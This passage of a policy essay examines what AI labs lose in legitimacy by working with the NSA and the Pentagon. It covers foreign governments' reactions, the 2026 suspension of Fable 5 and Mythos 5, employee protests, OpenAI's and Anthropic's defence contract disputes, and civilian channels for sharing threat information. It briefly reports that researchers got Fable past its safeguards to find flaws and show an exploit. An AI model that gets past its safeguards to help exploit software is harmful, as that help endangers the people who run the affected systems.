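Yet foreign governments have accepted another kind of NSA certification for years. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, some 30 countries, including Germany, Japan and India, recognise one another's security certificates for products such as firewalls, and the NSA runs the American part. Private laboratories do the testing against published requirements, and countries accept foreign certificates only up to a fairly basic level of assurance. Hickok's prediction is therefore probably right about a secret scheme run by the NSA, but too broad if it means that foreigners will reject anything the agency has approved.

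### What governments have done

Foreign governments have mostly kept working with American institutes and companies that have intelligence ties. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The American institute announced its task force with the NSA that same week, and the other nine members still went ahead with the network. They have since run joint tests, including one in ten languages led by Singapore. In December 2025 the network took a new name that omits "safety", and Britain became its coordinator.

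No member seems to have left since the NSA gained its larger role in June 2026, but staying on a membership list requires almost nothing. A better measure would be whether the other members still send CAISI their unpublished results, now that CAISI publishes nothing in return.

Foreign purchases are also evidence against Hickok's view, though most of the known ones came before the order. In 2025 Britain signed a memorandum with OpenAI on using its technology in public services, Estonia arranged to give ChatGPT to secondary school pupils, and OpenAI and the software company SAP announced a service for German public offices. Paul Nakasone, the former NSA director, was on OpenAI's board throughout.

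Governments are also paying for alternatives. Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper article, reports that the EU is investing billions in supercomputers to catch up with the United States and China, and names the French company Mistral as Europe's only serious developer of leading models. South Korea chose five teams in 2025 to build national models. These programmes began before the June order and have obvious industrial motives, so they are weak evidence that governments are funding alternatives to avoid the NSA. In September 2026 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, announced talks with the leading AI laboratories and cooperation with international partners on testing models, so she is evidently still willing to work with American companies.

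### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Hickok also warned that few foreign businesses would want to depend on models that somebody could shut off overnight. She had a recent example in Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while a small group of partners used Mythos to defend networks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

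The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response to the problem and said it had damaged trust. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)), and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Some American organisations had received permission to use Mythos on 26 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still discussing access for its international partners with the government on 30 June.

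Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but Britain still lost the model along with everybody else, so cooperation on safety testing gave an ally no protection. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, presented the order to European readers as a reversal of the American policy, in place since 2025, of promoting AI exports. The settlement may not have helped foreign customers much either. Anthropic got them back, but it also moved closer to the American security agencies by promising the US government expanded early access to its most capable models, advance copies of its threat reports and membership of the vulnerability clearinghouse.

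### Surveillance and the fear of being cut off

A foreign customer may fear that the NSA will read its data or that the US government will cut off its access to a model, and each fear calls for a different remedy. Suppose a hospital in Hamburg uses Claude to summarise patients' records. It can remove the patients' names first if it fears surveillance, but it also needs a second supplier in case it loses access to Claude. Running an open model on its own machines would solve both problems, though the summaries would perhaps be worse. Renting space in an American company's German data centre wouldn't fully solve either problem. In June 2025, Microsoft's head of legal affairs in France told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that the American authorities would never obtain French data.

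Only the fear of surveillance is clearly a legitimacy cost of ties to an intelligence agency. The Commerce Department cut off Fable under export-control law and would have had that power even if the NSA had never tested a model. As the Brennan Center pointed out, the department also acted before the classified testing under the June order could have begun. A year earlier, Europeans were already worried about being cut off, when the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after American sanctions. Microsoft denied cutting off the court, but the court later decided to replace the company's software with a German product.

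The two fears would merge if an intelligence agency supplied the evidence for a suspension. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5* relays a White House official's claim that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings before the order, but the account is unconfirmed and the site is obscure. If the NSA's tests do lead to a future suspension, foreigners will reasonably blame the testing programme, and they may also blame the safety researchers who helped design the tests.

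A safety measure can also increase exposure to surveillance. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. That is a sensible precaution, but a Section 702 directive might reach the stored conversations if the law's broad definition of a service provider covers the company. A foreign customer has no way to find out whether such a directive exists.

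Most polls don't separate fear of intelligence agencies from fear of sudden suspensions. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) reports that 82 per cent of EU citizens want to depend less on technology from outside the EU, and 85 per cent want infrastructure under European control. A respondent could give those answers because of Snowden, Fable, the price of cloud storage or pride. To estimate how much a tie to intelligence agencies damages legitimacy, a pollster would have to ask about the agencies and the suspensions in separate questions.

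### Allies that want the agencies involved

Some governments would object if intelligence agencies stayed out of AI security. In Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the national cyber security centre is part of the agency that intercepts communications, so keeping such agencies out would exclude those governments' own experts. In April 2024 all four centres joined the NSA in publishing advice on how to deploy AI systems securely.

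Support goes beyond this group. In November 2023, agencies from 18 countries endorsed guidelines on secure AI development that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA had led the work on. The endorsers included the NSA and South Korea's National Intelligence Service, as well as civilian bodies from Germany, Japan, Chile and Nigeria. Endorsing the guidelines was easy because they were public and didn't give any agency access to anyone's model.

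Governments also tend to forgive one another faster than their citizens do. Germany's foreign intelligence service restricted its cooperation with the NSA in May 2015, after revelations that it had helped the Americans spy on European targets. It reportedly resumed full cooperation at the main site within about eight months, though nothing suggests the German public had changed its mind by then.

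Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are in the Five Eyes alliance with the United States, and its members share much of what they intercept. Approval from those four countries is little evidence of opinion in the countries that the alliance spies on. According to Social Europe, Chinese officials described even Amodei's September proposal to coordinate the pace of AI development as an American attempt to contain China, though it came from a company. They are unlikely to be less suspicious of proposals from Washington now that the head of the American intelligence agencies also leads the president's AI task force, which he says must ensure that the United States stays first (The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar*).

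Brazil may be a better test than Britain or China, because it is neither a close intelligence partner nor a rival of the United States. Nearly all Brazilians opposed American monitoring in 2014, and the share who believed that the United States respects its own people's freedoms fell further in Brazil than in Germany. But the network of AI institutes had no Latin American member when it began, so a loss of legitimacy there could not have shown up in its membership.

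## Judging the cost among AI lab employees

Employees who object to an AI company's new partner can hurt the company within weeks, whereas a foreign government may take years to turn away from an American testing institute. An engineer who dislikes the partner can refuse the work immediately and have another job within a month.

### Why a few departures matter

Few people can do the technical work of AI safety. Perhaps 1,100 people worked in the field full time in 2025, about 600 of them on technical research. A replacement also needs months to learn how the company's models and servers work.

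A tie that drives such people away can therefore reduce security overall. In the earlier example, a private firm stopped 80 of 100 attempts to steal a company's weights, and the NSA's help raised this to 84. Suppose Anna, who designed the company's limits on access to the weights, resigns over the tie, and six more attempts succeed because nobody maintains the limits as well as she did. The company now stops 78, fewer than before the NSA helped. Employees who stay but resent the tie may also increase the risk of insider theft.

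Employees can also expose a lab's secret ties to an agency. A civil-liberties group may wait years for a court to release a contract, but an employee who works on it can describe it to a reporter at any time, lawfully or not.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 under its senior intelligence official. The project was meant to use software to identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage, because analysts could no longer watch all of it. Google joined that year without announcing it. Employees argued about it on internal mailing lists, and the technology site Gizmodo broke the story in March 2018.

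Staff then wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About 4,000 of the company's 85,000 employees eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In October it withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because of those principles.

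Google gave up little money at first, since its share of Maven was reportedly worth about $9 million, though leaked emails suggested that the work could grow to $250 million a year. Other companies took over the work. The protest delayed Google's return to large defence contracts by about four years, until December 2022, when it won a share of a new Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Google also became less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the promises on weapons and surveillance from its principles.

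### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

At Anthropic, management itself refused the military's terms. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers, and six months later insisted on "all lawful uses", according to a later Anthropic court petition (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, so it did not hold out for a ban on surveillance of foreigners.

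Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from a court opinion. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label for products that could compromise government systems. Three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. The label also stops defence contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

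Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains why the results differed.

| | Section 3252, on defence systems | Section 4713, on federal purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
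| Ruling | Label unlawful, 27 August | Label lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the label | Label in force, request for a rehearing undecided |

The San Francisco court also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out. The Washington majority thought the label resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and was unconnected to its public advocacy. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why.

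In the majority's view, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the military's version after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court was satisfied that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also cited Claude's supposed refusals of government requests, though Anthropic had since resolved them.

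This reasoning matters to safety staff because building refusals into models is part of their job. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can treat that work as a reason to exclude a supplier, and a company that wants defence contracts may ask its researchers to do less of it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

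The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, kept using Anthropic's technology during the Pentagon's dispute with the company. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* reports that in April the agency was using Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. The article relies on two unnamed sources quoted by Axios. British intelligence services reportedly had access too, through the AI Security Institute. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to the later Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). Anthropic engineers who admired the company's stand against the Pentagon were therefore working for a supplier of the NSA.

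### OpenAI's agreement and the exclusion of the NSA

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on 27 February, the day Hegseth's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that allows "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused. The company said it still had three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It relied on technical control to enforce them. The models would run only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI could update, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work alongside the military.

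The first version of OpenAI's Defense Department deal barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and employees and customers objected. On 2 March OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, which also covers personal data bought from brokers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in a memo that the company should not have rushed the announcement (Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*). The word "intentional" leaves room for dispute, because the government calls its collection of Anna's emails to Marek incidental and could argue that reading them with OpenAI's model is not intentional surveillance of Anna.

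OpenAI also said on 2 March that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, welcomed this in a personal essay that month, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026). He wrote that the exclusion held "for the time being" and that OpenAI's leaders had committed to announcing any change publicly.

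The exclusion probably still holds for that contract. OpenAI's web page still included it in late July, and no change seems to have been announced by early December. But the two new clauses that OpenAI published do not mention the NSA, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exclusion is part of the contract or only an assurance. According to OpenAI's page, the agencies need "a new agreement" before they can use its services, while Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Altman as saying "a follow-on modification", which sounds easier to arrange.

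The exclusion is also narrower than it may sound to an employee. The journalist Jack Poulson, who resigned from Google in 2018 over a planned search engine for China, reports that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command at the time of the announcement. Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, so the contract does not contradict OpenAI's statement, but the same officer traditionally runs both Cyber Command and the NSA. The NSA can also get access to a model without buying services, by testing it under Executive Order 14409. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

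### Letters, resignations and cancelled subscriptions

On 27 February employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their companies to keep the limits Anthropic was fighting for. By 2 March it had nearly 900 signatures, about 800 from Google and 100 from OpenAI. A week later more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a court brief as individuals in support of Anthropic's lawsuit.

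Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware team, resigned on 7 March. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight, and lethal weapons acting without human authorisation, deserved more deliberation than they got. In late April about 600 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon within days.

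| Protest | Signatures | Known resignations in protest |
|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | About 4,000 | About 12 |
| Military contracts, Google DeepMind, 2024–25 | About 200 | At least 5 |
| Limits on military use, Google and OpenAI, February–March 2026 | Nearly 900 | 1 |
| Classified work, Google, April 2026 | About 600 | None known |

That is about one known resignation per 300 signatures. Signing is much easier than leaving, especially for people with unvested shares or a visa that depends on their job. The letters also asked the companies to change course, so many signatories presumably meant to stay and argue. A company that expected even a tenth of them to leave would greatly overestimate its losses.

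The count misses people who left without giving a reason or turned down a job offer. It also treats everyone alike, although losing one person who understands how a model's safeguards fail may matter more than losing 20 others. A company could get a better figure by comparing departures and refused job offers in its safety and security teams in the six months before and the six months after it announces a tie to a surveillance or intelligence agency.

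The protests have also become less effective. In 2018 Google gave up its contract, and in March 2026 OpenAI kept its contract but tightened the wording within three days. Google does not appear to have changed anything after the letter of April 2026. Because several companies are ready to supply the Pentagon, one company's refusal now hinders the military less and may benefit its competitors.

The Decoder reported that some of OpenAI's customers also reacted quickly, cancelling their ChatGPT accounts and moving to Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store. Sensor Tower, a market research company, estimated that Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT claimed more than 1.5 million participants, but it counted people who had only shared a message. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users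 at the time, so even 1.5 million cancellations would have been one user in 600. The bad publicity probably worried OpenAI more than the lost subscriptions.

### Whether a company can check classified use

Employees who accept government work usually rely on contracts and technical safeguards. Barak defends this approach, though he would have preferred OpenAI to stick to science, health care and education, and he thinks AI could give a government a bureaucracy that never leaks or disobeys an illegal order. He argues that companies should measure and track the risk of mass surveillance as they already do for biological weapons and cyberattacks. In his view, OpenAI's control of its safeguards gives it a chance to learn how. He also thinks the safeguards "do not need to be perfect" to prevent mass surveillance, because it requires so many requests.

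Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose officials hide 100,000 improper requests among 10 million proper ones, and an automatic check flags only one improper request in 1,000. The check would flag about 100 of them, so the operation would be very unlikely to escape notice altogether.

Readers who replied to the essay, not all of them AI company employees, doubted a check could tell the two kinds of request apart. Sorting a list of names looks much the same whether the people on it are suppliers or protesters. If the check flagged proper requests just as often, it would raise 10,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in 100 would be genuine. The engineers reviewing the flags would need to know where each list came from, which the military might not tell them. If the system kept no record of the requests, they also could not look for a pattern later. One reader thought OpenAI would struggle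 to reach even a 50 per cent chance of stopping the Pentagon if it were determined to use OpenAI's models for lawful mass surveillance.

A different reader questioned what OpenAI could do if it caught a violation. The company says it could end the contract, but government contractors generally have little right to do so, and OpenAI might owe heavy damages if a judge read the clauses differently. Barak replied that the dispute was highly unlikely to reach court and that a case would at least expose the surveillance. Another reader pointed out that the Pentagon could switch to a different supplier or an open model within about a year, so only a change in the law would solve the problem. Barak agreed that the law should catch up.

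Barak also conceded that proper and improper use might be harder to tell apart in intelligence work, so he was glad that OpenAI was not working with the intelligence agencies yet. An NSA analyst's ordinary job includes searching private messages for people of interest, so a check for such searches would flag nearly everything she did. Barak's argument is therefore weakest for the intelligence agencies, which the exclusion covers.

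The Google employees who wrote to Pichai in April took the opposite position to Barak. They argued that the company could not see or stop harmful uses on classified networks, and that refusing the work was the only sure way to avoid them. Microsoft had a similar problem in 2025 without any classified network of its own. In May it said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the NSA, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft, which said it did not look at customers' content, cut off some of the unit's services in September. By then, some of its employees had been protesting against its work for the Israeli military for more than a year.

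Employees may not be able to find out what their company has signed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that calls for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates". The document was released after The Intercept sued for it. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it had rejected the clause. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. OpenAI may well be right, but an employee who has not seen the signed contract has to take its word for it.

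On the whole, the sceptics have the better argument about intelligence work, and Barak has a reasonable one about a cloud service for ordinary military offices. Neither argument shows what staff would think of an agency that only warned the company about hackers.

### Whether staff would object to security help

All of the protests above were against selling AI to the military or other state customers. In a threat briefing, an agency gives information to the company, and the company need not supply a model. Someone who refuses to help the NSA read messages may be quite happy for the agency to warn her employer that a foreign service is about to attack it.

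There appears to be no publicly known staff letter or resignation over security help alone, though there have been several occasions for one. OpenAI put Nakasone on its board in 2024. In April 2026 it offered its model for cyber defence to federal agencies and the other Five Eyes governments, and hoped to set up channels for sharing threat intelligence (Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026)). The NSA was reportedly testing Mythos that month. In June Trump gave the NSA its role in testing models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes similar defensive work with NATO and with the cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland.

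Employees' silence about intelligence work in the spring of 2026 is fairly good evidence that few objected strongly, because they were already organised and had objected to the Pentagon contract within days. Hundreds signed letters about military and classified work, but none is known to have organised against the NSA's reported use of Mythos, even though that model can help attackers as well as defenders. Silence about private briefings is much weaker evidence, because most employees would never hear of them. Google's dismissals in 2024 may also have discouraged people from speaking up.

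In early 2018 nine influential Google engineers refused to build an "air gap", which physically separates a customer's computers from everyone else's. The feature would have improved security, and RAND now recommends something similar for model weights at its highest security level. The engineers objected because Google needed it to win sensitive military contracts, and management postponed the work. Staff may therefore resist even a purely protective measure if they think it will help win such contracts. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 gives them reason to suspect this, since the partnerships it offers cover both security and government access to the newest models.

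Help with security may also drive away staff who have no objection to the NSA's politics. RAND's higher security levels involve vetting employees and may restrict their travel and conversations. Foreign researchers have the most to fear from such measures, and American AI depends on them. MacroPolo, a research group, found that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37 per cent in the United States.

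In June 2026, a US government order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suddenly cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from models their own company had made. The order came from the Commerce Department, not an intelligence agency, but a researcher from Shanghai who hears that the NSA will help vet staff may expect the same treatment and take a job in London or Beijing. She would probably leave without signing a protest letter, so before agreeing to any vetting, her employer should ask its foreign safety staff in private what they would do.

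## Choosing terms that reduce the cost

If the foreign staff say they would leave, the employer can refuse the vetting and keep the rest of its relationship with the agency. Other audiences' objections can also shape an agreement. A safety body can ask for six terms, each of which reduces security somewhat.

| Term | Audience it reassures most | Security it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian body receives the information first | Civil-liberties groups, foreign governments | Some speed, and secret details the civilian body cannot handle |
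| The agency uses the information only for defence | Company staff, foreign publics | Spying that might have stopped an attacker |
| No data about users goes to the agency | Users at home and abroad | Clues to who is behind a misused account |
| The safety body publishes what it shares and finds | AI ethics researchers, foreign testing institutes | Surprise, if attackers learn what defenders know |
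| An outsider with access checks the arrangement | Critics of the agencies on the left and right | Staff time, and a slightly higher risk of leaks |
| The tie ends on stated conditions | Company staff | Warnings, if the tie ends at a bad moment |

Congress tried the civilian channel nationally in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act encourages companies to send the government technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website, by protecting them from lawsuits over what they send.

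### Why privacy groups wanted Homeland Security to receive the reports

Congress debated the Act less than two years after the Snowden disclosures. In March 2015, 26 organisations and 22 security experts signed a letter objecting to a draft (ACLU, 2015). The organisations included EFF, CDT and the Brennan Center, along with conservative groups such as FreedomWorks. The letter's first complaint was that the draft gave the NSA automatic access to whatever companies shared, including personal information.

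They also argued that this access would make the programme less effective. After the PRISM stories, large technology companies had said they would not voluntarily give the NSA their users' information, so a channel straight to the agency might receive fewer reports. A second letter, *Coalition Letter Strongly Opposing CISA*, added that letting companies share information directly with the NSA would hold back the development of civilian expertise.

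The Department of Homeland Security, which was to receive the reports, shared some of these concerns. Its deputy secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, warned that sharing with other agencies "could sweep away important privacy protections", according to The Hill. The Daily Dot reports that he wanted the department to be able to "apply a privacy scrub" to the data first.

### What the 2015 Act did

The final law gave the privacy groups part of what they wanted. Its text, in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, makes DHS the main entry point for electronic reports. The president may add a second entry point at another agency after notifying Congress, but not at the Pentagon or the NSA.

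However, DHS must pass the reports on automatically and in real time to the other departments involved, including the Pentagon. It can delay or alter them for a privacy check only under controls that the heads of all those departments have agreed to, so in practice the Pentagon can veto a filter meant to protect people from the NSA. New America's *51 Civil Society Groups and Security Experts Tell Congress They Oppose Cyber* (2015) lists this automatic sharing among the reasons the groups still opposed the bill that December. They also objected that its sponsors had attached it to a must-pass spending bill, much as they now object to renewing Section 702 through the defence bill.

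Suppose Anna's team finds a web page that imitates her company's login screen. She enters its address in the system, and DHS's server sends it to the other participants, so a bank in Ohio can block the page before anyone there sees it. The NSA also receives the address, and may recognise it from Marek's mail. Using the civilian channel has reduced security very little, but it hasn't kept any of this information from the NSA. A safety body that wants real separation has to ask what the civilian body passes on, and whether that body can refuse to share it.

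### How much was shared, and what reviewers found

MeriTalk reports that DHS received 9,888,099 of these technical signs, called indicators, through the automated system in 2021 and 809,844 in 2022. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department also received indicators but did not count them. According to The Record, the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, partly because nobody had a plan for recruiting and keeping them. The DHS inspector general attributed the fall in indicators largely to one federal agency, which stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns. The programme was meant to collect warnings from companies, but it had come to depend heavily on that agency.

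The quality of the shared information was also a problem. DHS OIG (2022), the inspector general's review of 2019 and 2020, found limited progress in improving it. A later report by several inspectors general, summarised by Mondaq, found that agencies were reluctant to pass on what they received and often could not move information from classified systems to unclassified ones. An AI company using a civilian channel should therefore expect fewer classified details than the NSA could give it directly.

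The privacy results are better. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that recent inspectors' reviews have not found personal information shared in violation of the Act. But the Act only requires a company to remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to a threat, so a company can share a good deal of personal information without violating it.

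The channel also depends on how well the civilian body is staffed, funded and prepared. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that CISA, the DHS agency that runs the system, now sends fewer alerts because it has less staff and money (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). The DHS inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (September 2025) found that CISA had met the Act's requirements but had no final plan for the automated system if the law expired.

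### Whether the Act is in force

The law expired four days after that report. Inside Privacy reports that Congress restored it on 12 November 2025, but only until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before Trump signed a retroactive renewal on 3 February (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap funding law then extended it to 11 December 2026, so it was still in force in early December. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that Congress had not yet agreed on the spending totals for a longer budget.

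Few people in this dispute are trying to end the programme. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will not allow a long renewal unless it also bans the government from pressing social media companies to remove posts. The House has passed a ten-year extension as part of its defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but the Senate is deadlocked over that bill.

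Another lapse in the Act could weaken GOLD EAGLE, the new Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws, without affecting the NSA's testing of models. In Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), industry associations say the administration has made clear that the clearinghouse depends on the Act's protections. Even while the Act is in force, the law firm Ropes & Gray advises companies to confirm that it protects what they share. Daniel thinks the present definitions arguably cover much of what AI companies need, but wants Congress to add distillation attacks explicitly.

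He also said that sharing had changed little during the past year's uncertainty, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. Established partners evidently trust one another enough to keep sharing for a while without a secure law.

### Britain's National Cyber Security Centre

Britain chose a different design in 2016, when it opened the National Cyber Security Centre as part of GCHQ. The centre has its own chief executive and a public office in London, publishes advice that anyone can use, and reports yearly on its work. In the year to August 2025 it dealt with 204 nationally significant incidents, up from 89 the year before.

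The centre's staff can use GCHQ's secret knowledge without waiting for another department to release it, so this design probably gives up less security than the American one. British companies also know whom to contact. The centre has promised not to share details of a company's incident with the data protection regulator without the company's consent, which removes one common reason for not reporting.

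A promise to keep the same details from GCHQ would make little sense, because the centre is part of GCHQ. The centre is also not covered by Britain's Freedom of Information Act. GCHQ, like the NSA, sometimes wants to keep a software flaw secret so that it can use it. Since 2018 it has published an outline of how it decides. It starts from the assumption that it will disclose the flaw, the centre's chief executive chairs the senior committee, and a judge-led commissioner reviews the process. This puts someone whose job is defence in charge of the decision, but outsiders never see the individual cases.

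A British bank may find this reassuring enough, but a ministry in Brasília has less reason to, since GCHQ may be trying to intercept its communications. The British model therefore suits a safety body that faces mainly domestic critics and mainly needs speed. A safety body that depends on foreign testers would do better with a separate civilian organisation that can refuse to pass information on, even if its warnings arrive later.

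### Zelikow and colleagues on civilian leadership

Zelikow and colleagues, who argue for an alliance because of the danger of a surprise attack, also considered whether the partnership between governments and AI companies should be civilian. They expected private companies to do most of the work because no government could match their money and staff. When they wrote in December 2024, officials in Washington and London wanted the civilian AI institutes to lead, and Zelikow's group was "reluctant to second-guess these choices".

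They gave reasons for the choice. Arms export rules and habits of secrecy tend to obstruct work with allies, while civilian leadership may "help sustain political support in a coalition". They also pointed out that the best researchers come from many countries, and enough of them have to believe the work makes more than one country safer. They mentioned that a company could put its security work in a separate subsidiary, though this would be expensive and could fragment the company.

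This is weaker support for a civilian channel than it first appears. The authors were partly deferring to officials, and American officials have since given the NSA the leading role in testing models for cyber capability. But the reasons given for a civilian channel have held up better than the policy, because American AI companies still depend on foreign researchers.

### Limiting purposes and keeping user data out

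A promise to use information only for "defensive purposes" is hard to enforce. Since 2018 the Pentagon has used the phrase "defend forward" for operations inside foreign networks that are meant to stop attacks before they reach the United States. Under that doctrine, an officer could break into a foreign server and sincerely call it defence. A safety body should instead list the acts it permits. For example, the terms could let the agency use a reported flaw to warn, protect or repair, but forbid it from using the flaw to enter anyone's system or delaying the repair.

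The 2015 Act tries to do this with a closed list of permitted uses. Agencies may use what companies send "solely for" cybersecurity and certain other purposes, including responding to specific threats of death or serious economic harm and prosecuting espionage and trade-secret theft. An AI company might welcome the last of these. The final list was somewhat narrower than the March 2015 draft, which would have let police use the information for crimes involving any level of physical force. The privacy groups still thought it went far beyond cybersecurity. When a list has five or six permitted purposes, officials can usually find one that covers what they want to do.

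Even a precisely worded promise can fail if the agency already has the information. Suppose a company reports a flaw that the NSA's hackers found a year earlier and are still using. The company cannot tell whether the NSA has broken its promise. A dated log of reports would help an overseer who can see the NSA's records find out.

Personal data is easier to keep out, because most warnings do not need it. Anna can send the address of the false login page and a digital fingerprint of the attacker's software without sending any of her colleagues' emails. The NSA's director told Congress in 2014 that he did not want people's personal data in such reports because it would slow down sharing. This suggests that a term excluding personal data would do little to hinder sharing in ordinary cases.

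Helping an agency investigate an attack threatens a company's legitimacy more when the attacker is a user. If someone is using a chatbot to plan a break-in or to distil the model, the account's messages and payment details may be the best evidence of who he is. The company could withhold these unless a court orders their release, while still telling the agency how the attack works.

No contract can override such an order, or a Section 702 directive to a company the law covers. A safety body should therefore promise not to volunteer user data, but it should never promise that the agency cannot get it. The internet companies had trouble in 2013 partly because their customers had assumed that agencies could not get their data.

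### Publishing, and who checks

The 2015 Act exempts what companies share from freedom of information laws and requires the government to withhold it. This protects companies whose servers have security flaws, but it also prevents researchers from using those laws to learn what an AI safety body told the agencies. The body has to publish that information itself if the public is to see it.

The agreement should reserve the body's right to publish its reports, since CAISI's case shows how quickly publication can stop when somebody else controls it. One workable clause would let the agency see a report 30 days before release and ask the body to remove particular passages, giving reasons. After 90 days the body could publish everything except classified passages. Ethics researchers could then examine the test methods, and foreign institutes would get something in return for their own results.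 The clause fails if the agency classifies most of the report, so the body should also publish the number of passages removed.

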